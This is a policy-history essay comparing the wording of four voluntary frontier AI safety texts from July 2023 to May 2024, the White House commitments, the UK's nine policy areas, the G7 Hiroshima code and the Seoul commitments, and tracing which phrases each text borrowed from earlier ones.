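# How wording passed between frontier AI commitments, from the White House in July 2023 to Seoul in May 2024

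## Which four texts are compared, and how can copying be shown?

Frontier AI commitments are voluntary safety promises that governments have sought from the companies building the most capable AI models. Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments brokered four such texts: a set of commitments that companies made at the White House, a British request for company safety policies, a code of conduct from the G7 (the group of seven large industrial democracies), and a second set of company commitments at a summit in Seoul. None of them is law. They cover many of the same topics and share many phrases, some identical for a line or more. Their agreement would be decent evidence for the views they share if several governments had reached those views separately, but four texts that descend from one draft are closer to a single opinion repeated.

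### The four texts

Seven AI companies made the eight White House commitments on 21 July 2023, and eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is a company pledge with a government preface. It has four pages and about 1,600 words, about 1,200 of them in the commitments, which are grouped under safety, security and trust. The companies intended the commitments to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the preface, the Biden administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

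Next, in September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The exact day of the request is uncertain. The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, gives the date only as "last month". In a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, the UK Government (2023) reported formal talks with frontier AI organisations from 4 September onwards but did not mention the nine areas.

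The UK Government published a guidance paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), alongside the companies' answers. The Emerging Processes paper describes possible practices in each of the nine areas, so that readers could compare the company policies with them. The government called it a "potential menu" and said it was not mandatory. The paper runs to roughly 17,000 words, about ten times the length of the White House document, while the list of nine areas fits on a single web page. Six companies published policies the same day. The UK Government now lists seven on a companion page with the same title: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

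On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code). It is eight pages long, about 2,400 words, and lists eleven actions. Governments wrote it, and in a statement the same day the G7 leaders (2023) called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to it. These organisations include universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as companies. The code is meant to give voluntary guidance while governments work on more lasting rules. Its eleven actions expand eleven shorter Guiding Principles, which the G7 published in draft on 13 October and finished on the same day as the code.

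On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments. The text, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is again a company pledge and, at about 900 words, the shortest of the four. It was meant to get each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. A safety framework is a document on how the company will assess severe risks and what it will do at set thresholds. The text combines a list of existing practices with newer paragraphs on thresholds. The UK Government has since added further signatories, most recently in February 2025.

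### The vocabulary

The British definition of a frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Seoul text has nearly the same definition. The White House text has a higher threshold. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than any released at the time (the examples given include GPT-4 and Claude 2). The red-teaming promise therefore covered no model on the market on the day it was signed. The G7 used a looser term, "advanced AI systems", which includes generative AI and foundation models (large general models that other people build products on).

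Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. All four texts treat theft of the weights as a risk because anyone who has them can run the model.

Provenance data record where a piece of content came from, such as which model generated it. A watermark is a signal inside the content itself. In text, it might be a slight preference for certain words that readers wouldn't notice but a detector could pick up over a long passage. The UK Government warned that another model can remove this signal by paraphrasing the text. A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report a flaw. Software companies have long paid them, but they are harder to apply to AI models, because people may disagree about what counts as a flaw and nobody may know how to fix it.

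### The overlap of autumn 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments |
| September 2023 | UK request, in nine areas |
| 13 October 2023 | G7 Guiding Principles, in draft |
| 27 October 2023 | Emerging Processes paper and first company policies |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Guiding Principles, final, and Hiroshima code |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments |

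The publication dates in the middle of this table can't by themselves show which text borrowed from which, because they mark the end of drafting, and two sets of texts were being drafted at the same time in October 2023. The British government took part in both, since the UK belongs to the G7. It sent out its request before the G7 draft appeared and published its long paper afterwards, so a phrase that appears first in the G7 draft could still have come from the British government. The G7 texts also circulated outside the governments before release. The European Commission opened a stakeholder survey on the draft principles on 13 October, and Reuters saw a document on the code before the leaders agreed to it.

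We can be more confident about the order of the July and October texts, because the White House text had been public for more than three months when the Hiroshima code was published.

### Four kinds of evidence

Explicit acknowledgement is the easiest evidence to use. In the Emerging Processes paper, the UK Government wrote that many leading companies had committed to six of its nine processes in July 2023, so its drafters clearly knew the White House list. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on existing commitments, "like those made at the White House in July". That is useful evidence, but it is a company's reading of the code rather than the G7's own account. In the code itself, the G7 credited its own Guiding Principles and the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, but not the White House commitments.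 Even a clear acknowledgement rarely shows which sentences a drafter took.

Long identical runs of words are better evidence of copying. Two people who describe the same practice independently will share nouns, because they are naming the same things, but they will not share conjunctions, asides and hedges for line after line. Official prose is full of stock formulas, so a shared phrase like "including, but not limited to" is not evidence of copying. A run is stronger evidence the longer and more unusual it is. A carried-over phrase is one that reappears in a later text with little or no change, and there are many besides the one below.

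The order of a list can also be evidence of copying. The Seoul commitments list eight existing practices in the same order as the eight White House commitments. Eight items can be ordered in 40,320 ways. That number overstates how unlikely a chance match would be, since some orders are more natural than others and red-teaming was always likely to come near the top, but independent drafters would still have been unlikely to choose the same order for all eight.

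Shared changes are subtler. A shared change is a departure from an earlier text that two later texts have in common. The White House document contains no commitment on training data. The ninth British area is "data input controls and audits", and the eleventh principle in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* has the same five words. Neither drafter can have found them in the White House text. Either one took them from the other, or both had a third paper in front of them. Editors of medieval manuscripts reason in this way about scribes: two copies with the same peculiar mistake have an ancestor in common. (The G7 dropped the five words two weeks later, so a reader who compared only the final texts would miss the link.)

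### Could both texts have a common source?

These resemblances don't prove that one text came from another, because the drafters in Washington, London and the G7 may all have been describing the same thing. Company practice is a plausible common source, since the British paper partly collected processes that some developers already had in place. Another possible source is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general guide that the US standards agency published six months before the White House commitments. The White House gave that framework in its second commitment as an example of the shared standards that companies might adopt.

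The objection has two versions. In the first, the common source is a practice that companies followed. This explains why the texts cover the same topics and use many of the same technical terms. It cannot explain a long run of identical words, because a practice has no wording, and it only poorly explains a long list in the same order.

In the second version, the common source is a document. Runs of shared wording and matching order are then much weaker evidence that one text copied the other, because both could have copied the same source. A good acknowledgement can rule this out for the material it covers. Shared changes can rule out a narrower possibility, that two later drafters each worked only from the earlier text. Otherwise, the only way to test the explanation is to check the proposed source. The NIST framework could account for a repeated sentence only if it contained that sentence,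 not just similar advice in other words. Its structure does not support the explanation either. NIST organised the framework around four functions (governing, mapping, measuring and managing), and neither the eight White House commitments nor the eleven G7 actions follow that plan.

### One sentence in two texts

The first White House commitment, on red-teaming, lists five things for testers to examine. The second item on the list is cyber skills, because an AI system could help someone find flaws in software, exploit them and use them in an actual operation. The sentence unexpectedly adds that such skills "could also have useful defensive applications" and that a developer might properly want them in a system.

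The same item is again second in a list in the first action of the G7 code. The G7 version adds "Offensive" before "cyber capabilities" and replaces the White House's "aid" with "enable" in the phrase about discovering vulnerabilities. The remaining words are identical, ten before the verb and 27 after it. The last 21, from "bearing in mind" to the end, are the remark about defence.

A rough calculation can rule out chance. Suppose that a second writer who had matched every word so far had an even chance of matching the next, which is generous because real prose is much less predictable. A run of 27 matching words would then occur about once in 134 million attempts.

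Common practice is hardly a better explanation for the shared wording, and the Emerging Processes paper is a good control. The UK Government published it three days before the code, about the same danger, while taking part in the G7 process itself. The paper's example of a dangerous cyber capability is "producing code to exploit software vulnerabilities". Its list puts cyber first, ahead of deception and of biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and doesn't mention defence. So people who knew the subject well, writing in the same month, put the point quite differently. The practice of testing models doesn't require a list of dangers to mention that one of them might make a good product feature, but the White House text and the code both add such a remark, and only to cyber.

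The neighbouring lines also suggest copying. The code's list begins with all five White House items in their original order, then adds two new ones. Other details suggest that someone adapted an existing list. The item on weapons drops a comma, turning the White House's "design, acquisition" into "design acquisition", which makes little sense. Just below the list, the code refers to organisations "making these commitments", a phrase that would be natural in a company pledge but is out of place in guidance from governments. The new word "Offensive" also fits slightly awkwardly with the remark about defence that follows it. Together with the dates, this evidence makes it very likely that the code took its wording from the White House text or a closely related one.

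The published texts don't show who added the cyber sentence to the G7 code. American officials are the obvious guess, because their government had promised in July to work on an international code. But the text was public by October, so any delegation could have copied it in, as could a company or an international body that sent in comments. The sentence appears only in the code, and is absent from both the draft principles of 13 October and the G7's final *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The drafters may have added it in the last two weeks of October, or it may have been in a working version of the code for longer.

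It is also unclear whether whoever copied the sentence used the version published on 21 July or an unpublished one from the weeks before. If it was an earlier White House draft, the sentence still passed from the White House to the G7. But if the sentence began in a paper that a company sent to the White House, and the same paper later reached the G7, then both texts took the sentence from that paper, and whoever wrote it was outside both government and the G7.

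## Where did the White House wording come from?

The White House commitments became public on 21 July 2023, but the drafts apparently never did. The source of the wording has to be inferred from press reports from that spring and from the final text, which in a few places shows signs of having been pieced together.

### May 2023 in Washington and Luleå

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for building safeguards into their products. The White House then held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. The administration described both meetings in its fact sheet of 21 July, which the online policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

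The European Union was planning its own voluntary AI code. On 31 May, EU and US officials met in Luleå, Sweden, for the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, expected the EU's AI Act to take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called far too late, and she wanted the code to fill the gap. *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (Blenkinsop, 2023) reported that she promised a draft "within the next weeks". Officials would then ask industry for comments and invite companies to sign a final version, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2023).

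Three of the four companies from the May meeting were also represented in Luleå. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke on a panel with Vestager, and Sam Altman of OpenAI took part in the talks, according to The Times of Israel's *EU, US prepare common code of conduct on artificial intelligence* (2023).

The American side was supportive but less specific. Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, said the council could help establish voluntary codes open to like-minded countries. In the AI section of their joint statement (White House, 2023), the two sides agreed to give more attention to generative AI in their existing work on standards, but they did not mention a code of conduct.

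### What was in the European draft?

Most of what we know about the draft comes from one journalist, Mark Scott, who covered the meeting for Politico and spoke to Vestager at the end of it. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him a few days later in *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*. Scott said the Commission had written a two-page briefing note by itself and Vestager had handed it to Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, over lunch. He didn't know whether the Commerce Department or the National Security Council would agree to it. The plan was to turn it into a transatlantic code and present that to the G7 in the autumn.

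This doesn't fit very well with the public announcement. Ford (2023), in *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report*, recorded Vestager presenting the code as a joint EU-US initiative. If Scott was right, the only written text at that point was European.

Reports give few details of the code's content. Vestager tweeted that the code could include watermarking and external audits. The law firm Covington (2023) described the goal as non-binding standards on risk audits, transparency and other requirements for developers.

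The Commission does not appear to have published the note or any longer draft. On 27 July, eight weeks after Luleå and six days after the White House announcement, the Washington think tank CNAS still called the code "upcoming" in *US-EU AI Code of Conduct* (2023). The most likely explanation is that the project moved into the G7. Raimondo had said in Luleå that the council's work would end up in the G7. In *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the Commission also traced its work with G7 partners back to the Luleå announcement.

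Some of the note may have reached the White House text, as there are some resemblances. Both projects asked companies for voluntary promises to cover the years before regulation. The fifth White House commitment covers watermarking. In its preface, the White House also promised to work on an international "code of conduct", which was Vestager's term, but in the fact sheet it promised only an international "framework".

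But these are resemblances of purpose and topic, and the note's reported emphasis on audits doesn't match the White House document, which never uses the word "audit". The first commitment does include outside testers, but they look for weaknesses, while an auditor checks a company against a standard. The eight commitments also take up about 1,200 words, while two pages at the White House document's density would hold about 800. So the note may have contributed an idea or a phrase, but it probably wasn't the draft the Americans worked from, though only the note itself could confirm that.

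### The eight commitments and their possible sources

The White House text contains few references. The table summarizes each commitment and lists any earlier standard or practice that the text mentions.

| Commitment | Forerunner mentioned in the text |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, using people inside and outside the company | None |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | NIST framework |
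| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Companies' protection of their trade secrets |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | Existing bug bounties |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | None |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | None |
| 7. Give priority to research on societal risks | None |
| 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | None |

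NIST's framework is the only published document among these forerunners. Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* states that the commitments as a whole correspond with it but does not show which passages match.

Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reports that Google, OpenAI and others had already agreed, with White House encouragement, to let hackers test their systems at the DEF CON convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. That agreement could explain why the companies were ready to promise outside red-teaming, but it doesn't explain the list of five dangers that testers should examine.

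Some of that list probably came from people who were already evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. One item is the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate". The quotation marks are in the original, which usually means the writers took the word from somebody else, though they didn't say from whom. The phrase "dangerous capabilities" also appears in the second and sixth commitments. Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Amodei using it in Luleå seven weeks earlier, when he argued that the difficulty of detecting such capabilities was a huge obstacle to dealing with them. A two-word phrase is too little to show that he was the source, but it does show that someone at one of the seven companies was using this vocabulary before the text appeared.

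The third commitment plausibly came from the cybersecurity meeting that the companies requested. Its standard is also corporate, because each company must protect its model weights about as well as its most valuable secrets.

The report described in the sixth commitment closely resembles a system card, though the drafters never used that name. Some developers were already publishing system cards with new models to describe each model's tests and limitations.

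The government seems more likely to have shaped the seventh commitment. The administration had already issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an order against algorithmic discrimination, and Harris met civil rights, labour and consumer groups that same month. The eighth commitment, on cancer, climate change and similar problems, is so general that almost anyone could have suggested it.

All of these links are in subject matter rather than wording. A system card, bug bounty page or research paper that contains the wording may well exist for some of the eight, but the evidence so far supports only the claim that the drafters were writing about things companies and researchers already discussed.

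### Who held the pen?

The press reports of 21 July don't name a drafter. The Associated Press, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), described the Biden administration as the broker. The administration said it had "secured" the commitments, which could mean that officials wrote them and companies agreed, or the reverse. The companies sent senior people to the ceremony. Yao (2023), in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*, identified Amodei, Smith, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Nick Clegg of Meta in a photograph. Their attendance shows that the companies endorsed the text, but it is little evidence of who wrote it.

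Two critics thought the companies had too much influence in any case, though neither claimed to know who had drafted what. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told the American public radio network NPR that corporate leaders should join the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could shape such rules to their own benefit while newcomers had no say.

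The finished text suggests more than one writer, or at least more than one round of editing, since a single careful author would probably have made its terms consistent. In the first commitment the drafters mentioned "transparency reports (described below)", but in the sixth, which describes them, they wrote only "reports". They also used two clumsy phrases, "major public releases of new models" and "new significant model public releases", for what seems to be the same thing.

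Some exceptions look like the work of company lawyers or product teams. The watermarking commitment leaves out content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as "the default voices of AI assistants", and applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed the watermark. Companies need to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only as far as disclosure is responsible. Government officials could have thought of all these exceptions themselves, and the last one makes sense for security reasons, but the specific mention of default voices suggests that a company with a voice assistant may have proposed it.

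The government's summary is also firmer than the commitments in places. In the fact sheet, the administration wrote that companies would test their systems "before their release". The first commitment doesn't include this wording, although the sixth implies testing before deployment. The fact sheet's sentence on watermarking covers AI-generated "content" in general, while the commitment covers only audio and visual content, which excludes a chatbot's written answers. Officials may have wanted more than the companies would sign, or they may equally have been simplifying for the press. We can't tell without the drafts.

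### Did the text only record what companies already did?

If the White House wording came from the companies' own practices, the later international texts spread those practices to other countries with government backing. Microsoft, one of the signatories, provided some evidence for this view. According to the newsletter Digital Watch, Smith said that the company was already implementing the commitments and going beyond them.

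The criticism is right about some of the eight commitments. A company with a bug bounty could meet the fourth by adding its AI systems to the programme. The third requires a level of protection that the company already gives to other secrets. The seventh and eighth commit companies to "advancing", "supporting" and "empowering" good causes, which a large AI developer could hardly fail to do.

It is much less convincing about the second and fifth commitments. Under the second, companies had to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Under the fifth, they had to develop watermarks or provenance systems, along with tools that could tell whether their own system had made a given piece of content. The drafters described the watermarking system as still to come. Red-teaming falls in between, since companies already did some of it, but they now promised it for every major release of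 a model within scope and admitted that the science was unfinished. Smith's remark also covers only Microsoft, and a company has an interest in presenting itself as ahead of its promises.

Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, gave a different reply, calling the commitments "a good start, but it's just a start" and saying that everything depended on implementation. He promised to use every federal lever to enforce them, but also said that legislation was necessary. The White House did not clearly explain how it would hold companies to the commitments. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, doubted that technology companies would keep voluntary pledges.

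A better defence than the one Zients gave is that writing down an existing practice turns it into a public promise. A company that later drops the practice breaks that promise, and its competitors come under pressure to make the same promise. Officials said before the announcement that they expected other companies to see the same obligation. This defence works only if the written version is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach, which is more true of watermarks than of "empowering" safety teams.

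### A text meant for export

The administration intended the commitments to spread beyond the United States. In the July fact sheet, it said it had already consulted 20 governments on them. These included the other six G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK) and South Korea, which would co-host the Seoul summit ten months later, as well as Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The list has four EU member states but not the EU itself, despite Vestager's lunch with Raimondo.

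The administration also said it wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the G7 process, which it called a critical forum for developing shared principles, and it mentioned the coming UK safety summit and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI. So the reuse of White House phrases in later texts was consistent with the administration's stated aims. Digital Watch reported these plans under the heading "Minimal impact on the international front", which proved a poor forecast, at least for the wording.

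"Consulted" could mean that diplomats sent a full draft and asked for changes, or that they described the plan over the phone. In July the administration wrote that it had consulted governments "on" the commitments. In the September White House fact sheet for the second group of companies, it wrote that it had consulted the same 20 governments "in developing" them, which gives those governments a larger role. There is no public record of any of them asking for a change. But if British, Japanese and other officials did see drafts, they could have had White House wording before 21 July.

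### The September version

The eight companies that joined in September were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), keeps commitments three to eight of the July document unchanged but differs from it in several other places.

| Passage | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Preface | Government preface, with the promise of an international code | None |
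| Subject | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Responsibilities | No distinction between companies | Differ with a company's role and with the system's capabilities |
| Models in scope | More powerful than the current industry frontier | More powerful than the company's own best model |
| Red-teaming (1) | Attention to all five listed dangers | Attention to them "where relevant" to the model and its use |
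| Red-teaming and information sharing (1 and 2) | No legal qualifier | Consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts |

The change of scope widened the promises. Any model that beats the whole industry also beats its maker's previous best, so for any given company the September wording covers every model that the July wording would have covered, and more. A company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 would not have had to red-team its improved models under the July wording until one of them overtook the leaders, whereas the September wording covers its next improvement. Without this change, the red-teaming promise might have meant almost nothing for some of the new signatories.

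The other changes gave companies more leeway. Several of the eight sell software or services to other businesses, so they care about contracts and how responsibility is divided between a supplier and its customers. On the day of the July announcement, BSA, a trade group for such companies, said its members looked forward to working with the administration. The new qualifiers are the best sign we have of companies changing the wording, because we can compare two dated versions. But officials could have added the qualifiers before anyone asked. If the companies did ask, Menaldo's complaint needs a small correction, because the companies that joined later had some say over the text, though only after the larger firms had settled most of it.

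Both versions were public before the G7 released its draft principles in October, so these differences can help show which one a later text borrowed from. A later text that has the phrase about privacy laws and contractual obligations, or the sentence on different roles, probably drew on the September version. The absence of this wording is weaker evidence for the July version, because a drafter working from the September text could have cut it. The cyber sentence that the G7 code repeats doesn't help identify the source, because it is identical in both versions.

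## How did the UK turn eight commitments into nine policy areas?

In September 2023, while the White House was signing up a second group of companies, Michelle Donelan wrote to companies that had signed in July. All seven of the July companies answered the UK request, though Google's answer came from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The UK Government described the recipients only as "several leading AI companies", so Donelan may also have written to others that never published a reply.

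### A letter known from its replies

Donelan's letter does not appear to be public, so the best evidence for its contents is in the replies. The most revealing reply, Google DeepMind (2023), refers to "questions in your letter", some about things the company already did and others about practices it was still building or exploring. In Washington the companies had agreed to a common text, but the British government asked each company to describe its own policies, so a company could answer without promising anything new.

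Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* covers nine areas and gives the same answers the company had already sent in a letter dated 5 October. If Donelan wrote in September, as the government said, Anthropic replied within five weeks. The government wanted the policies before the summit opened on 1 November, but her exact deadline is unknown. It is also unclear whether she asked the companies to publish their answers from the start or wanted private answers first.

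The request fitted one of the five summit objectives that the UK Government had announced when it opened formal talks. That objective was to discuss the "appropriate measures" that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. The government used nearly the same phrase in the Emerging Processes paper, which it hoped would inform discussion of "potential appropriate measures".

Scully (2023), a government minister, later gave a different order of events in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, telling Parliament that the seven companies had published their policies in response to the Emerging Processes paper. This can't fully explain the policies, because Anthropic's letter is three weeks older than the paper. But the drafters showed the paper to the companies before publication. The companies could have adjusted their answers to suit it, and the drafters could have taken ideas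 from answers they had already received. So the publication dates don't show who borrowed from whom when the paper and a reply are similar.

### How much of the letter's wording can we recover?

Anthropic's nine headings match the government's list almost word for word. The UK Government's *Policy Updates* page on the summit website also groups all seven replies under the nine headings, but this is weaker evidence. The page has separate entries for two subjects that Google DeepMind answered together, so whoever built it was fitting the replies to a list.

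Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have "audit" in the last heading, where the government's published list has "audits". The singular may come from the letter, but one missing "s" is very weak evidence.

Some of Google DeepMind's headings are longer than the government's. The company uses "Post-Deployment Monitoring for Patterns of Misuse" and "Priority Research and Investment on Societal, Safety and Security Risks", where the government's list has only "preventing and monitoring model misuse" and "prioritising research on risks posed by AI". Google DeepMind may have copied the fuller wording from Donelan's letter. It may instead have taken "patterns of misuse" and "societal, safety and security risks" from the G7 draft of 13 October, which contains both phrases and predates the company's published reply by two weeks.

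Google DeepMind wrote that the government had asked about "7 areas", yet it answered on all nine. Donelan's first list must have covered misuse, because the company said it was addressing "your questions on both areas", meaning vulnerabilities and misuse, in one place. The list therefore can't have lacked both of the areas that the government later called additional, misuse and training data. Donelan may have grouped the questions under seven headings, or the number may be a mistake.

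The reply ends with a section called "AI for Good", which matches none of the nine areas. Google DeepMind began the section by welcoming "the opportunity to identify areas where AI can help", which sounds like a response to a request. Showcasing beneficial uses of AI was another of the five summit objectives, so Donelan may well have asked about such uses.

### Mapping the eight commitments onto the nine areas

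The UK Government's Emerging Processes paper divides the nine areas into three groups. It lists responsible capability scaling first, then "6 that many leading companies committed to in July 2023", and then two that it calls additional. The sentence about July doesn't mention the White House, but the eight commitments would yield six areas if the UK merged two of them and dropped another.

| UK area | White House commitment | Main change in the Emerging Processes paper |
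|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | None | New |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | 1. Red-teaming | Tests before, during and after training |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | 2. Information sharing; 6. Public reports | Much more information for governments |
| 4. Security controls including securing model weights | 3. Protection of model weights | Covers whole systems and their suppliers |
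| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 4. Rewards for finding flaws | A reporting process, with or without rewards |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | 5. Marking of AI-generated audio and images | Covers text as well |
| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 7. Research on societal risks | Adds technical safety research |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | None | New |
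| 9. Data input controls and audits | None | New |
| None | 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | Dropped |

The six areas that carried over follow the order of the White House commitments, except that the sixth commitment moved up to join the second. The matching order is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The companies read the list in much the same way. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), the post that introduced its reply, picked out five steps, on red-teaming, security, provenance, research and information sharing, and tied each to a White House commitment. Google DeepMind linked the fourth commitment to its reward programme for people who find flaws. Together, the two companies connected all six subjects with the July commitments. None of Microsoft's five steps concerned scaling, misuse or training data.

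The full paper confirms that the UK Government merged the second and sixth commitments into the third area, which covers both the reports that companies publish with their models and the information they give to governments and other companies. Under the White House text, companies would publish reports on their most powerful models. The UK Government suggested that they also give governments details before training begins, including the planned computing power and their reasons for believing that the training run is safe. They would then send updates during training. The public would get a less detailed version, without commercially sensitive facts or instructions for producing dangerous behaviour.

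For the research area, the UK shortened "societal risks", the wording of the July promise, to "risks" in its heading. The text under the heading lists ten subjects for research, from understanding the inner workings of models to preventing online crime. The list still includes discrimination and privacy, which the White House text emphasised.

The paper omits the eighth commitment. Although it includes praise for AI's opportunities, none of its practices involves building AI to fight disease or climate change. It mentions benefits only as something for companies to consider, for example when they assess a model's risks or decide whether to publish its weights. Donelan may have asked about "AI for Good", but the government left the subject out of its published list of nine policy areas.

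### Phrases that survived under the new headings

The UK paper is much longer than the White House document, so most of the text under its headings is new, but it reuses a few phrases from the earlier document.

The White House list of dangers for red-teamers has an item on biological, chemical and radiological risks, covering the "development, design, acquisition, or use" of weapons. The British text mentions capabilities that could help people in "developing, designing, acquiring, or using" such weapons. Both give the three kinds of weapon and the four actions in the same order. Neither includes nuclear weapons, which an independent writer might have added. The British drafters apparently kept this item while rewriting the one on cyber skills.

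Another example is the sixth commitment, in which companies promised to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The British paper has "domains of inappropriate and appropriate use". Reversing the order would be an odd change to make on purpose, so it may be a copying error or the result of someone writing from memory.

### What is responsible capability scaling?

The area with no forerunner in the White House text is also the most ambitious. A company would decide in advance how dangerous a model could become before the company must add safeguards or stop. The UK Government set out seven practices:

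1. Assess the risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
2. Set thresholds that limit how much risk the company will accept.
3. Decide which extra safeguards each threshold requires, then assess the risk that remains once they are in place.
4. Fit the safeguards to the stage of development or deployment.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready.
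6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Hold people inside the company accountable, and let outsiders check that it is following its policy.

Suppose a company wants to avoid deploying a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks, one of the government's own examples. It first defines a threshold in terms of specific test results, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had reached it. It also sets a lower threshold as a buffer, so that it acts before the model reaches the more dangerous level. When the model reaches a threshold, the company informs the government, adds the promised safeguards and assesses the risk again. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company may have to pause training, or reduce access to a model already in use.

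The first assessment comes before training because a model can do harm without being released, for example if someone steals it. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* also recommends small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones. A company that first uses a model internally can learn from any problems before offering it to the public, but it can't take back weights it has published.

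Outsiders can verify thresholds only if the tests are precise, but the drafters doubted that such tests could reliably detect every risk. They therefore also allowed companies to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings. This is sensible, since a model might be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test, but it makes the policy harder to check because experts may reasonably disagree about a forecast.

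The UK paper also borrowed from older kinds of risk management. It suggested that a company might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British health and safety regulation.

### Where did the idea come from?

The closest known model is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) announced on 19 September, more than a month before the Emerging Processes paper. The policy defines a series of capability thresholds and attaches stricter requirements to each. Anthropic called the resulting steps AI Safety Levels and modelled them loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

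*Responsible Scaling*, a report by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues for the think tank IAPS, called this policy "the original example" of its kind. The British term adds "capability" to the policy's name, and both documents tie safeguards to thresholds and include a pause. The White House text has neither, so these ideas must have come from elsewhere.

Neither the dates nor Anthropic's own account settles whether the government took the heading from Anthropic. Donelan could have sent her letter before or after 19 September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply on this area, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea, agreed that such a protocol was important and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. The next sentence begins, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could mean the government's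 support, in which case the government had been promoting the idea before 19 September, but it more naturally refers to Anthropic's own belief in such policies. Even if the letter came first, formal talks with companies had begun on 4 September, and officials may have heard about the policy before it was public.

Another possible source is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals (now METR), was working on the same idea. The first version of Anthropic's policy links to the centre's website. The government's Emerging Processes paper thanks the centre, and one of the centre's researchers sat on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce. Both Anthropic and the British drafters therefore had contact with the centre, which could explain why the two documents resemble each other.

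Academic and company researchers had published related proposals. The drafters cited *Frontier AI Regulation* by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in a footnote, but only for a point about training data. Google DeepMind mentioned its recent publication on extreme risks, in which it had argued that companies should test for dangerous capabilities. In its reply, the company wanted such tests to inform risk assessments throughout a model's life. This covers part of responsible capability scaling, but not the commitment to specific safeguards in advance.

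The paper's acknowledgements don't mention Anthropic's policy. Besides the Alignment Research Center, they list four Oxford academics and organisations including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the RAND Corporation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute. These contributors commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. The government didn't say who suggested what, so we can't credit any of them with the scaling section.

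Anthropic promised to pause or delay when its ability to scale "outstrips" its ability to follow its safety procedures, while the government recommended preparing to pause when a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards. These passages are close in meaning but share no long run of words, so the wording offers little evidence of borrowing. The documents also differ in scope. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, such as large-scale destruction with biological weapons, while the British practices extend to fraud and other harms. Anthropic adopted its policy unilaterally, whereas the government wanted companies to notify the authorities when a model reached a threshold.

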